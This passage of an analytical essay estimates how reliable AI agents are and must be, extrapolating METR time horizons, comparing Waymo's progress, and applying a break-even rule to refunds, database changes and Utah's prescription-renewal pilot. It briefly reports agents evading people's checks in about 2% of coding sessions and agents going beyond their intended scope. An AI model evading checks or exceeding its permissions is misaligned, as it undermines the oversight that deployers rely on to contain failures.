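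The 50% horizon has also grown faster than the 80% horizon. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 220-fold and the 80% horizon about 100-fold. OpenAI's internal success rates may show the same pattern. On the curve fitted to them, the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, while the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16.

### Extrapolating to three nines

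Nobody has measured a 99.9% horizon, but two simple curves give an idea of how short it might be. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. This is called a constant hazard. The chance of success then halves with every additional 50% horizon:

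p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 99.9% horizon is h × log2(1/0.999), or h/693.

For the logistic curve, solving for t gives

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, then 4^(1/β) = 5 and 1/β is about 1.16. The 99.9% horizon is h divided by 999^1.16, or about h/3,000. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was only a fourteenth of its 50% horizon, the curve is flatter and the result far more extreme. The table applies all three shapes to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours:

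| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% | Logistic, shape of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 75 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 19 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a person two days would be 99.9% reliable only on tasks that take a person about a minute, or much less.

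If the curve keeps its shape as it moves to the right, the 99.9% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. To reach today's 50% horizon, it would need 9.4 doublings under a constant hazard, 11.6 under the first logistic curve, and 18.9 with the Opus 4.6 shape. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 2.8, 3.5, or 5.7 years, respectively. At the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025, the first two would take 5.5 and 6.7 years.

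### Why short tasks may not follow the curve

Applying the same kind of extrapolation to people gives an absurd result. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a reanalysis by Hamilton that uses a Weibull curve, p(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ). A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard, while a lower κ means that the risk per minute appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and Ord has since concluded that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. For people, the estimate was about 0.37, which would put their 99.9% horizon at one 48-millionth of their 50% horizon. Someone with a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task would then be 99.9% reliable only on tasks lasting up to about a thousandth of a second. Yet analysts using THERP assume that an operator reads a digital display correctly 99.9% of the time, a task that takes much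 longer than a millisecond.

The error could also go the other way. In all these curves, failures vanish as tasks get shorter, but some failures have nothing to do with length. An agent may misread a name, or a tool may be down. If such failures occur on one task in 200, the agent has no 99.9% horizon, because it can't reach that success rate on tasks of any length. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where shortening a task hardly makes it easier, is a warning sign.

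More fundamentally, the curve mixes how the risk changes during a task with how much tasks differ from one another. Zhao proves that any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, with some hazards higher than others. Ord's original idea of a constant hazard might therefore be true of every task even though it doesn't fit the whole set.

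Repeated runs can help to separate the two. If each task had a constant hazard, an agent would be as likely to succeed in four runs out of four as to succeed once at a task of the same kind four times as long. The 50% horizon for succeeding in all four runs (pass^4) would then be a quarter of the ordinary one. Merlet Echavarría, whose analysis of METR's runs Zhao cites, found that the ordinary horizon was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times as long. In Zhao's model, this means that for tasks of equal difficulty, failure rates fall faster as tasks get shorter than the curve for the mixed set suggests. The 99.9% horizon would be about 1/58 of the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, or about 17 minutes if that length is 16 hours.

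The answer ranges from a tenth of a second to 17 minutes, depending mostly on whether the employer knows in advance how hard a task will be for the agent. The 17-minute figure is an extrapolation, but it gives good reason to think that agents can be much more dependable on one well-understood kind of work than their results on METR's mixed set of tasks would suggest.

Models can also do worse on the same steps when those steps are part of a longer task. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When it had 48, the model got the first 24 right in only 573. A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, lost even more accuracy. The longer lists of numbers in the request caused the largest part of the drop. These were artificial tasks and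 small models, but if larger agents behave the same way, a company could gain reliability by giving them work in short pieces with short instructions.

### Nines gained per year

If the horizon grows exponentially, agents gain nines of reliability at a steady rate. For a task of length t much shorter than the 50% horizon h, the logistic curve gives a failure rate close to (t/h)^β, so each doubling of h divides the failure rate by 2^β. With a doubling every 3.6 months, agents gain almost exactly β nines a year. The gain is 0.86 nines a year if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, 0.53 if the curve has the same shape as Claude Opus 4.6's, and 1.0 under a constant hazard.

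Scores on fixed sets of tasks show what has actually happened:

| Tasks | First and last model | Failure rate | Nines gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks of four minutes, from the fitted curves | GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 50% to 5.5% | 0.33 |
| Princeton's 26 airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to the best model by May 2026 | 79.5% to 15.4% | 0.33 |
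| Princeton's 26 airline tasks | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 39.7% to 20.5% | 0.86 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-5 (August 2025) to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.3% to 0.7% | 1.3 |

The two long records happen to show the same improvement, a third of a nine a year, which means a tenfold cut in failures every three years. During the first, METR's 50% horizon grew from four minutes to almost two working days, but the agent with the longer horizon still failed about one four-minute task in 18, if the fitted curve is right. The second probably overstates the progress, because Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model of its generation and better ones existed at the time.

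The records covering short periods seem to show failure rates falling much faster, but they depend on very few results. GPT-5.5's advantage over GPT-5.2 is 15 successful runs out of 78. The whole telecom gain is about three tasks out of 114, and OpenAI and Anthropic each ran that test on their own models with their own setups. Some of the acceleration may still be real, since the doubling time of METR's horizon has also roughly halved. Success rates on OpenAI's delegated research rose between March and October, but for tasks of two to four hours the improvement works out to only about 0.26 nines a year.

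The best agent on the airline tasks has 0.8 nines. At a third of a nine a year, agents would reach three nines on those tasks in about seven years and nine nines in about 25. At 0.86 nines a year, they would reach three nines in under three years and nine nines in about ten. These estimates differ so much that the average rate over the past three years isn't very useful for predicting when agents will reach either level.

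### Is each nine as hard as the last?

Under Karpathy's rule, which VentureBeat published, every nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. The rule has the same mathematical form as METR's trend, though people often cite it against optimistic forecasts. If effort is steady, the number of nines rises in a straight line under the rule, just as it does when the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Optimistic forecasters and the people who cite the rule against them can therefore agree that the number of nines grows linearly and still differ by a factor of three on how fast.

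If each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes equal effort, the success rate can't keep rising in a straight line. In *New Paper*, a post about the first version of their Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that agents would be 100% reliable in three years if their reliability scores continued to rise linearly. They don't believe this will happen, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

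In their later results, overall reliability went from 0.69 for the worst model to 0.87 for the best, over 26 months. If that increase continued in a straight line, the score would be perfect in another 19 months, and agents would supposedly never vary, never be confused by a reworded request and always know when they were wrong. If the shortfall from a perfect score instead kept shrinking by the same proportion each month, it would take almost six years to fall from 0.13 to 0.013. These scores aren't success rates, so neither calculation predicts when agents will reach 99.9% success.

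Rabanser and colleagues think that high-stakes autonomous work needs three to five nines of reliability before the nature of the remaining failures stops mattering. They think agents based on language models are not on track to get there, though they say time will tell. Their argument for equal difficulty is persuasive, but it doesn't by itself show that progress will be slow. The pace depends on how fast effort grows. AI companies spend far more on development than they did three years ago, and AI now does some of the work. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

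Later nines may well be harder to gain than earlier ones, because developers have fewer failures to learn from. In a thousand runs, an agent that fails 5% of the time will fail about 50 times, while one that fails 0.1% of the time will fail about once. The most common faults also tend to appear first, as in the older software that Littlewood and Strigini studied, so fixing a later one reduces the failure rate less. If each nine took a hundred times as much effort as the one before, the worst case in Google's handbook, a company that increased its effort tenfold each year would gain only half a nine a year.

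A better language model can remove thousands of different failures from an agent at once, including ones nobody has noticed, whereas developers of ordinary software repair faults one at a time. That may be why the telecom failure rate fell so quickly. Hardly anyone has measured agents at 99.9% or 99.99% reliability, so it is unknown whether better models still reduce failures this way at those levels.

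### What self-driving cars suggest

Karpathy's view comes from his work on cars at Tesla, where he led the computer-vision team from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that the company had gained two or three nines of reliability in about five years. That would be 0.4 to 0.6 nines a year.

Waymo has a longer public record. It began as a Google project in 2009, gave its first driverless ride on public roads in 2015, and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Until then, the best public measure of its progress was how far its test cars drove in California before the software disengaged or the safety driver had to take over. In the company's reports to the state, the average distance was about 1,200 miles in 2015, 11,000 in 2018 and 30,000 in 2020. This is an improvement of 1.4 nines in five years, or 0.28 a year,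 close to the long-run rate for agents.

The measure is crude because each company decided for itself which interventions it had to report. The pace of improvement was fairly steady even though effort increased as Waymo grew from a research project into a company with thousands of employees. Each nine therefore probably took more effort than the last, contrary to the equal-effort view.

In 2021, when Waymo began carrying passengers in San Francisco, the average distance fell to about 8,000 miles, a loss of more than half a nine in a year. The cars were driving in harder places, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean they had become worse at driving. Their failure rate depended on the operational profile as much as an agent's does.

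In the newest crash data, Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. That means about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, or 6.2 nines of reliability per mile, which is 0.7 of a nine better than human drivers by the company's own comparison. A system that learns from data can therefore become extremely reliable at one job. Reaching this level took 17 years, detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and staff who can advise a car remotely when it meets a situation it can't handle.

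Waymo's crash figures show no visible tenfold improvement, or another "nine" of reliability, since the service grew large. In December 2023, a Waymo study of its first 7.1 million driverless miles found 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That is slightly better than the figure today, three years and many more miles later, but it rested on only about three crashes, and Waymo has since added new cities and motorways.

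Agents could improve faster than self-driving cars did. A developer can run an office task thousands of times overnight without endangering anyone, and can put a new model into service within weeks. But companies keep giving agents longer and more varied work, whereas driving has stayed much the same job since 2009. If each new kind of work lowers agents' reliability by half a nine, as San Francisco seems to have lowered Waymo's, the failure rate that customers see could stay flat for years even as each model improves on the last.

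### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a fixed set of short tasks with carefully checked answers, which somebody ran on every new model for several years. Suppose today's best agent fails 5% of them. The views then lead to very different failure rates two years later:

| Nines gained per year | Failure rate after two years | Expected failures in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
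| 0.86 (METR's trend with a fixed curve) | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.33 (the long records) | 1.1% | 11 |
| 0.1 (each nine much harder than the last) | 3.2% | 32 |

A thousand tasks would be enough to distinguish these trends and, at 39 cents a run, would cost less than $400 per model. Checking the answer key would cost more, because two errors in it would make the fastest trend seem to stall at 99.8%, just short of three nines.

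The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons would give an earlier signal. METR expects all horizons to grow together, which would keep the ratio about the same, but it more than doubled between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. To measure the ratio properly, METR would need a more flexible curve that can fit easy and hard tasks separately, and it has suggested using one.

Running the failed tasks again would also show whether the remaining failures are random. Retries and votes can remove random failures with little effort. If the agent always fails on the same tasks, somebody has to find the cause of each failure or wait for a better model, and Karpathy's estimate of the work is more likely to be right.

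## Which deployments the gap makes premature

Companies have to decide what today's agents may do on their own before the trends settle. An 80% success rate is enough for some jobs, but others require reliability so high that nobody could run enough tests to demonstrate it. The success rate needed depends on how much harm a failure does and how much the agent saves when it succeeds.

### The break-even rule

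Suppose an agent works without review. Each task it takes over saves the company an amount s, it fails at a rate f, and a failure costs L on average, counting harmless failures as zero. The company gains if

f × L < s

The highest acceptable failure rate is therefore s/L, and the agent needs log10(L/s) nines. It needs one nine if a failure costs ten times as much as a task saves, and three if it costs a thousand times as much. For now, the rule assumes that the people who do the work today never make mistakes.

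In *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), an organisation chooses the policy that maximises the expected value of the work minus the weighted costs of computing, failures and human attention. The paper warns that a company can delegate too little, wasting an expensive engineer on repetitive work that is easy to check, or too much, handing an agent tasks that are hard to verify and could do widespread damage.

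L has to include losses that fall on customers, or the company will set its standard too low. Courts make the company pay for some of those losses. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer.

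Averages also deal badly with losses that nobody can undo. As *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) points out, the benefits of automation build up gradually over many successes, while the costs can arrive all at once. A company that goes bankrupt in March never collects the savings it expected by December. The rule therefore needs a second condition, a cap on irreversible harm:

tasks per year × chance of irreversible harm per task ≤ yearly cap

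The cap has to be above zero, since a company that accepted no risk couldn't let people do the work either.

### A refund agent with 10,000 requests a day

Imagine that a clerk costs $3 per refund request and an agent 50 cents, so the agent saves $2.50 per request, or $25,000 a day. The table shows what remains after the cost of wrong decisions:

| Success rate | Wrong decisions | Net gain per day at $20 each | At $100 each | At $1,000 each |
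|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 a day | $15,000 | −$25,000 | −$475,000 |
| 99.9% | 10 a day | $24,800 | $24,000 | $15,000 |
| 99.999% | 1 every ten days | $24,998 | $24,990 | $24,900 |

The agent breaks even at a success rate of 87.5% if a mistake costs $20, 97.5% if it costs $100 and 99.75% if it costs $1,000. A 95% agent can therefore be a good investment for a shop whose mistakes cost $20, but would lose a lot of money for one whose mistakes cost $1,000. At $100 per mistake, going from 99.9% to 99.999% gains only $990 a day, which might not pay for the testing.

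The best agent on Princeton's simulated airline tasks succeeded 84.6% of the time. At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 requests a day would make 1,540 wrong decisions and lose money even if each one cost only $20. Real requests may be easier than those tasks. If the agent matched the best score on the telecom test, 99.3%, it would make 70 mistakes a day and gain $18,000 a day even if each mistake cost $100.

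Review can make the 95% agent profitable. If a three-minute check costs $1.50 and catches 90% of mistakes, checking all 10,000 daily tasks costs $15,000 and prevents $45,000 of losses at $100 per mistake. This turns a daily loss of $25,000 into a gain of $5,000. At 99.9%, the same checks would prevent less than $1,000 of losses a day, so the company should review only a sample.

A company can send only the doubtful cases to people. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) found, in a public log of business transactions, that stricter rules for involving a person raised the share of cases that ended safely but made people step in more often per case. A company can estimate this trade-off from its own logs before it has an agent.

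The calculation treats mistakes as random, but customers affect which mistakes get reported and how often they happen. They complain when they are wrongly refused a refund but not when they are wrongly given one, so complaints understate the failure rate. They can also ask again after a refusal. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that approves the same refund on three tries out of five. If an agent wrongly approves a claim 5% of the time, a customer who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting the money. This is pass@k with a wrongful approval counted as the success, and the shop can prevent it by keeping the first decision when the customer asks again.

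### An agent that can delete production data

A hypothetical agent makes 200 changes a day to a company's live systems, or 73,000 a year, and each change saves $20 of an engineer's time. If the agent erases the main database, the company loses $50,000 with a working backup and $5 million without one.

If the company has a backup, the agent can erase the database once in 2,500 changes and still break even, which is 3.4 nines of reliability against that failure. Without a backup, the limit is once in 250,000 changes, or 5.4 nines, but at that rate the company has a one-in-four chance of losing everything within the first year. If its owners will accept only a one-in-a-thousand chance per year, the agent may erase the database at most once in 73 million changes, or 7.9 nines. Showing that the agent is that reliable would take about 220 million changes without an erasure, or 3,000 years of its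 work.

The company can meet the cap with a less reliable agent by removing its permission to delete data. If engineers are 99.9% sure that the permissions have no flaw that would let the agent erase data, the chance that it does so is at most one in a thousand, however often it tries. If the company also keeps a backup that the agent can't reach, and that fails to restore one time in a hundred for unrelated reasons, the chance of permanent loss falls to at most one in 100,000.

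The computer system has to enforce the limit, because an instruction to the agent isn't enough. In the coding sessions that Transluce examined, agents evaded people's checks about 2% of the time. The limit covers only deletion, so an agent allowed to edit records could still slowly fill them with wrong values, and the backup would copy the errors.

### Sorting jobs by what happens after a failure

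How reliable an agent must be depends mostly on how severe a failure would be, whether anyone could reverse it, whether anyone would notice it, and how many tasks the agent does. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) similarly separates the chance of a failure, the chance that it causes harm, and the severity of the harm. According to the paper, detection is especially important for agents because their failures can build up over several actions before anyone notices.

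If the average loss per failure grows tenfold, the required reliability rises by one nine. In the database example, being able to reverse the damage lowers the requirement by two nines. Running more tasks doesn't change the break-even rate, because savings and losses grow together. But with a fixed cap on total irreversible harm, running ten times as many tasks requires one more nine of reliability.

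| Use | Severity | Reversible? | Noticed? | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code that a person reviews | Low until someone installs it | Yes | Usually, through tests and review | Dozens of tasks a day |
| Watching AI training runs alongside ordinary alarms | Wasted computing | No | False alarms are, missed faults may not be | Continuous |
| Customer refunds | Low | Mostly | Wrong refusals are, overpayments rarely | Thousands a day |
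| Unattended changes to live systems | High | With a working backup | Outages are, corrupted data often isn't | Hundreds a day |
| Renewing prescriptions | High | Sometimes | Often late | Potentially thousands a day |
| Controlling an industrial plant | Very high | No | At once, but too late | Continuous |

The most detailed public figures for clinical orders come from Utah, where an AI agent made by Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions since early 2026. It handles about 190 common drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed to the patient. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its renewals in the first five months.

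The next table compares each use with the best available measurement. For code, the table uses an assumed 20 minutes to check each attempt and three hours saved by each success, so the agent saves time overall if more than one attempt in nine succeeds.

| Use | Required rate | Today's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed code | 11% success (0.05 nines) | 46% on tasks of two to four hours (0.3) |
| Watching training runs | No minimum if the alarms stay and false alarms are cheap | 79% (0.7) |
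| Refunds, at $100 per mistake | 97.5% (1.6) | 84.6% on simulated airline tasks (0.8) |
| Unattended system changes | 3.4 nines against erasure with a backup, 7.9 without | No rate for erasure; about 1.4 against severe misconduct in coding |
| Prescription renewals | About 3 nines against clinically important errors, as pharmacists achieve when dispensing | 91% agreement with physicians (1.0) |
| Industrial control | 5 nines per hour (SIL 1) to 8 (SIL 4) | No published rate; 2.2 for the hypothetical 95% agent doing six tasks an hour |

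The gaps for prescriptions and system changes are probably smaller than they look, because the two columns don't always measure the same thing. A physician may disagree with a prescription that contains no clinically important error, and most misconduct by coding agents does no lasting damage.

Coding agents easily meet the requirement when people review their code. Even the 25% success rate that OpenAI estimated for code that serves its models to users is high enough as long as computing is cheap, but Udinmwen reports that some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day. Letting agents issue refunds without review is premature at the tested success rates, though a shop could let an agent handle small, simple ones. Letting agents change systems unattended is premature wherever they could do damage that the company can't reverse. Agents' reliability is at least several nines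 too low to put them in direct control of a dangerous plant.

### The case for three to five nines

Rabanser and colleagues would require three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%) from agents that work autonomously in high-stakes settings, and less when a person reviews the output. An inconsistent coding assistant is a nuisance, but they consider highly variable output unacceptable from an agent running an industrial plant.

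The best argument against letting agents serve customers without human review is that agents fail unpredictably. If an agent fails 1% of the time and nobody can tell which cases it will get wrong, the company can't keep the dangerous ones away from it. The agent's own confidence is a poor warning, and no reviewer catches mistakes before they reach the customer, so the only protection left is a very low failure rate.

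Under the break-even rule, an agent needs three to five nines of reliability when a failure costs 1,000 to 100,000 times what a task saves, or $2,500 to $250,000 if each task saves $2.50. A serious medication error or a long outage could fall in this range, but an ordinary wrong refund doesn't. A shop that loses $100 per mistake would give up most of the savings for no good reason if it waited for three nines.

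The range of three to five nines is too lenient for industrial control. If an agent does six tasks an hour and one in fifty of its failures is dangerous, then at three nines it would still fail dangerously 12 times as often as SIL 1 allows. At five nines, it would meet SIL 1 but not SIL 2.

Princeton University wrote in a March 2026 response to NIST, the US standards agency, that no current agent comes close to three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%). This still holds for most realistic work, but on the simulated telecom tasks the best agent would reach 99.9% if it failed only one-seventh as often. The response also recommends stricter thresholds for some jobs than others, such as for a chatbot that handles payments compared with an internal research assistant, and this fits the examples better than a single range does.

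On the dashboard for its agent study, Princeton University advises companies to set minimum scores for consistency and safety before putting an agent into production. A minimum for consistency makes sense only alongside a minimum for success.

### The case for matching the person replaced

Engineering targets can seem irrelevant when the people now doing the work don't meet them. Pharmacists make dispensing errors on 1.7% of prescriptions, and they are still allowed to dispense. If an agent made half as many errors of the same kind, a rule that kept it out until it reached 99.9% reliability would cause the errors it could have prevented in the meantime. Waymo makes the same argument for its cars.

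The break-even rule can include the person's mistakes. If people fail at a rate h, the agent only has to justify the additional failures, so the condition becomes

f < h + s/L

If each refund mistake costs $100 and clerks get 3% of refunds wrong, the highest acceptable failure rate for an agent rises from 2.5% to 5.5%. The 95% agent, which lost $25,000 a day compared with perfect clerks, is now acceptable because it fails only 5% of the time. Where a failure costs far more than a task saves, s/L is almost zero and the agent has to be as reliable as the person it replaces.

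Matching the average human error rate isn't always enough, because an agent's mistakes can happen together. Suppose a new refund policy has a confusing clause. If 200 clerks each have a 5% chance of misreading it, about ten will, and their colleagues will probably notice. If one agent with the same 5% chance handles every request, the expected number of mistakes is the same, but there is a 5% chance that the shop gets every affected refund wrong.

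The comparison also has to cover everything the agent replaces. In a chemical plant, that may be an automatic controller and the operator who watches it, which together fail much less often than the operator alone would. An engineer about to delete a database may see the word "production" and stop, so the company would need to know how often engineers actually delete one, and hardly anyone publishes that figure.

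In Utah, even the comparison with physicians is hard to interpret. When the first physician asked for more information instead of approving a renewal, a second reviewed the case and usually disagreed that more information was needed. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, so some of the 9% disagreement reflects differences among physicians. But counting a renewal as right if either physician accepts it is generous, because it gives the agent two chances to pass and the second physician reviewed only cases the first had questioned.

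A fair test would show physicians a mix of prescription renewals by the agent and by other physicians, without telling them which were which. The reviewers so far have worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

### The case for net benefit

Sometimes the alternative to an imperfect agent is no service. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that Americans' failure to take their medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. If that share applies to the deaths, it amounts to about 37,500 a year. An agent that prevented a small fraction of them could do a lot of good even if it made far more mistakes than an engineer would allow.

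Out of 1,000 requests in the pilot, the agent recommended renewing about 720. Neither physician accepted the renewal in about 22 of those cases. If one in ten of the 720 patients would otherwise have run out of medicine, the agent helped 72. By this rough estimate, it did more good than harm unless an unjustified renewal is, on average, more than about three times as harmful as a missed one.

The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and nobody has published the real one. Pavelle's company sells the service, and his 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, whom a faster renewal wouldn't help. The argument for offering AI renewals is still strong, because the drugs aren't new to the patient and each renewal lasts at most 90 days.

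Easier service is a much weaker argument for removing the physician than for using the agent, because physicians in the pilot review the agent's work and patients can have both. Dropping the review saves only its cost and any delay it causes. If a physician's three minutes cost $7.50 and catch 90% of the 3% of renewals that neither physician would accept, the review is worthwhile when an unjustified renewal does more than about $280 of harm on average. Where physicians are so scarce that a review takes days, dropping it could be the better choice.

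The agent also held back about 280 of the 1,000 requests, and physicians thought 87 of those decisions were too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, says the company can tune the system to approve more. That would help some patients, but it would probably also increase the number of unjustified renewals, so the pilot's figures wouldn't apply to the new version.

Net benefit does little to justify the riskier uses in the table, because a shop already has clerks and a plant already has controllers that work. An accident at the plant would also harm people who didn't choose the agent, whereas Utah's patients know they are dealing with an AI and can go to a doctor instead.

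### What companies allow

Most companies that use agents supervise them closely. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. Among those deployed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. Of the respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people to check the output.

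The interviews show how the teams work around their agents' unreliability. One agent investigates faults and writes reports but can't change the live system. Another recommends repairs that engineers carry out. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with automatic tests. Many teams first gave their agents to their own employees, who can spot mistakes and suffer less from them than customers would.

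The agents can still be useful despite these limits. Among respondents who had compared their agent with other software or with people, 83% preferred the agent. Satisfied users are probably overrepresented in this group, because the survey reached people who build agents, and companies that had abandoned theirs had little reason to answer. Pan and colleagues collected the data between April and November 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since.

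Newer examples follow the same pattern. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes agents at the utility Duke Energy that coordinate simulations for planning the power grid, while engineers review the results and decide. At DBS Bank, 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos, and people are responsible for the final analysis. The ride-hailing company Lyft passes fraud and safety cases to people but doesn't prescribe every step for its agents. Lorica concludes that companies should limit what an agent can do more than how it reasons, and cautions that most of the published results come from the companies or their suppliers.

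Surveys of business leaders suggest that autonomy is spreading faster than control. In July 2025, 43% of 603 leaders trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or non-core work (Fortune, 2025). Two companies that sell automation services sponsored that survey. By November 2026, more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in how their organisations approve and control it (Pogorelec, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 2026). In another survey, 65% of enterprises had seen agents go beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 2026), but this share of companies doesn't show how often agents fail per task.

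VentureBeat surveyed companies about the riskiest kind of use in the table, letting agents change live systems after automated tests alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among companies with autonomous agents, the share that allowed this or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

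The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies with autonomous agents. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), published on 23 July, covered 157 enterprises and found that two thirds allowed or planned such changes. This may be the same July survey, with companies that have no autonomous agents counted too. Chance alone would rarely produce a 19-point drop in samples this size. But different, self-selected readers answered each time, and more of the August group made the final purchasing decisions. The share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so the change in respondents' roles doesn't fully explain the drop.

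In August, only 32% of the companies with autonomous agents allowed unreviewed changes, and only for particular low-risk agents or changes. This is consistent with the break-even rule if those changes are easy to reverse. The companies have reason to be careful, since 61% of those that test agents before release had seen an agent pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

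### What regulators allow

Utah is giving Doctronic's prescription-renewal agent more independence in stages. Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). In the second phase the company checks 10% of cases, and in the third it checks a random sample.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) runs for 12 months and requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the agent. Either side can end it at any time, which limits how long a bad agent can operate. Patients who are harmed can still sue, which makes the company pay for at least some of the agent's mistakes.

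The first phase is too small to show a low failure rate. Even 250 renewals without a failure would only support a failure rate below 1.2%. To show that it matches pharmacists' rate of about one clinically important error in 900, Doctronic would need about 2,700 checked renewals without such an error, or 27,000 renewals in total if it checks one in ten. Results from before launch can't replace these checks. Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, compared with 91% agreement on renewals in the pilot. However, the two figures cover different decisions.

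Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan beforehand and that the limited, monitored pilot was meant to gather data. Both sides have a point, since some of the evidence can come only from real use, but patients bear the risk.

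The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review, Vaidya reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026).

Aviation and industrial safety bodies have been more cautious. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI recommends starting with lower-risk uses and distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Neither document sets a success rate at which a language-model agent could take over a critical function.

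The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in functions at safety integrity level 2 and above. A less restrictive 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC distinguishes AI that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, AI that also needs other safeguards, and AI for which no known combination of methods is enough. An agent built on a large language model would be hard to place in the first group because nobody can trace its behaviour to written requirements.

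Princeton's response to NIST suggests adapting these standards for agents. It cites SOTIF, a car-safety standard for cases where a vehicle is unsafe even though every component works as designed. Agents often fail this way. The response also recommends that NIST set reliability requirements by type of use, as safety integrity levels (SILs) set them by the severity of an accident.

Until such rules exist, a plant operator can use an agent outside the safety system. The ISO and IEC report has a category for AI that plays no part in a safety function and is kept from interfering with one by other equipment. An agent that suggests more efficient settings could fit this category if an operator approves each change and a conventional shutdown system still handles emergencies.
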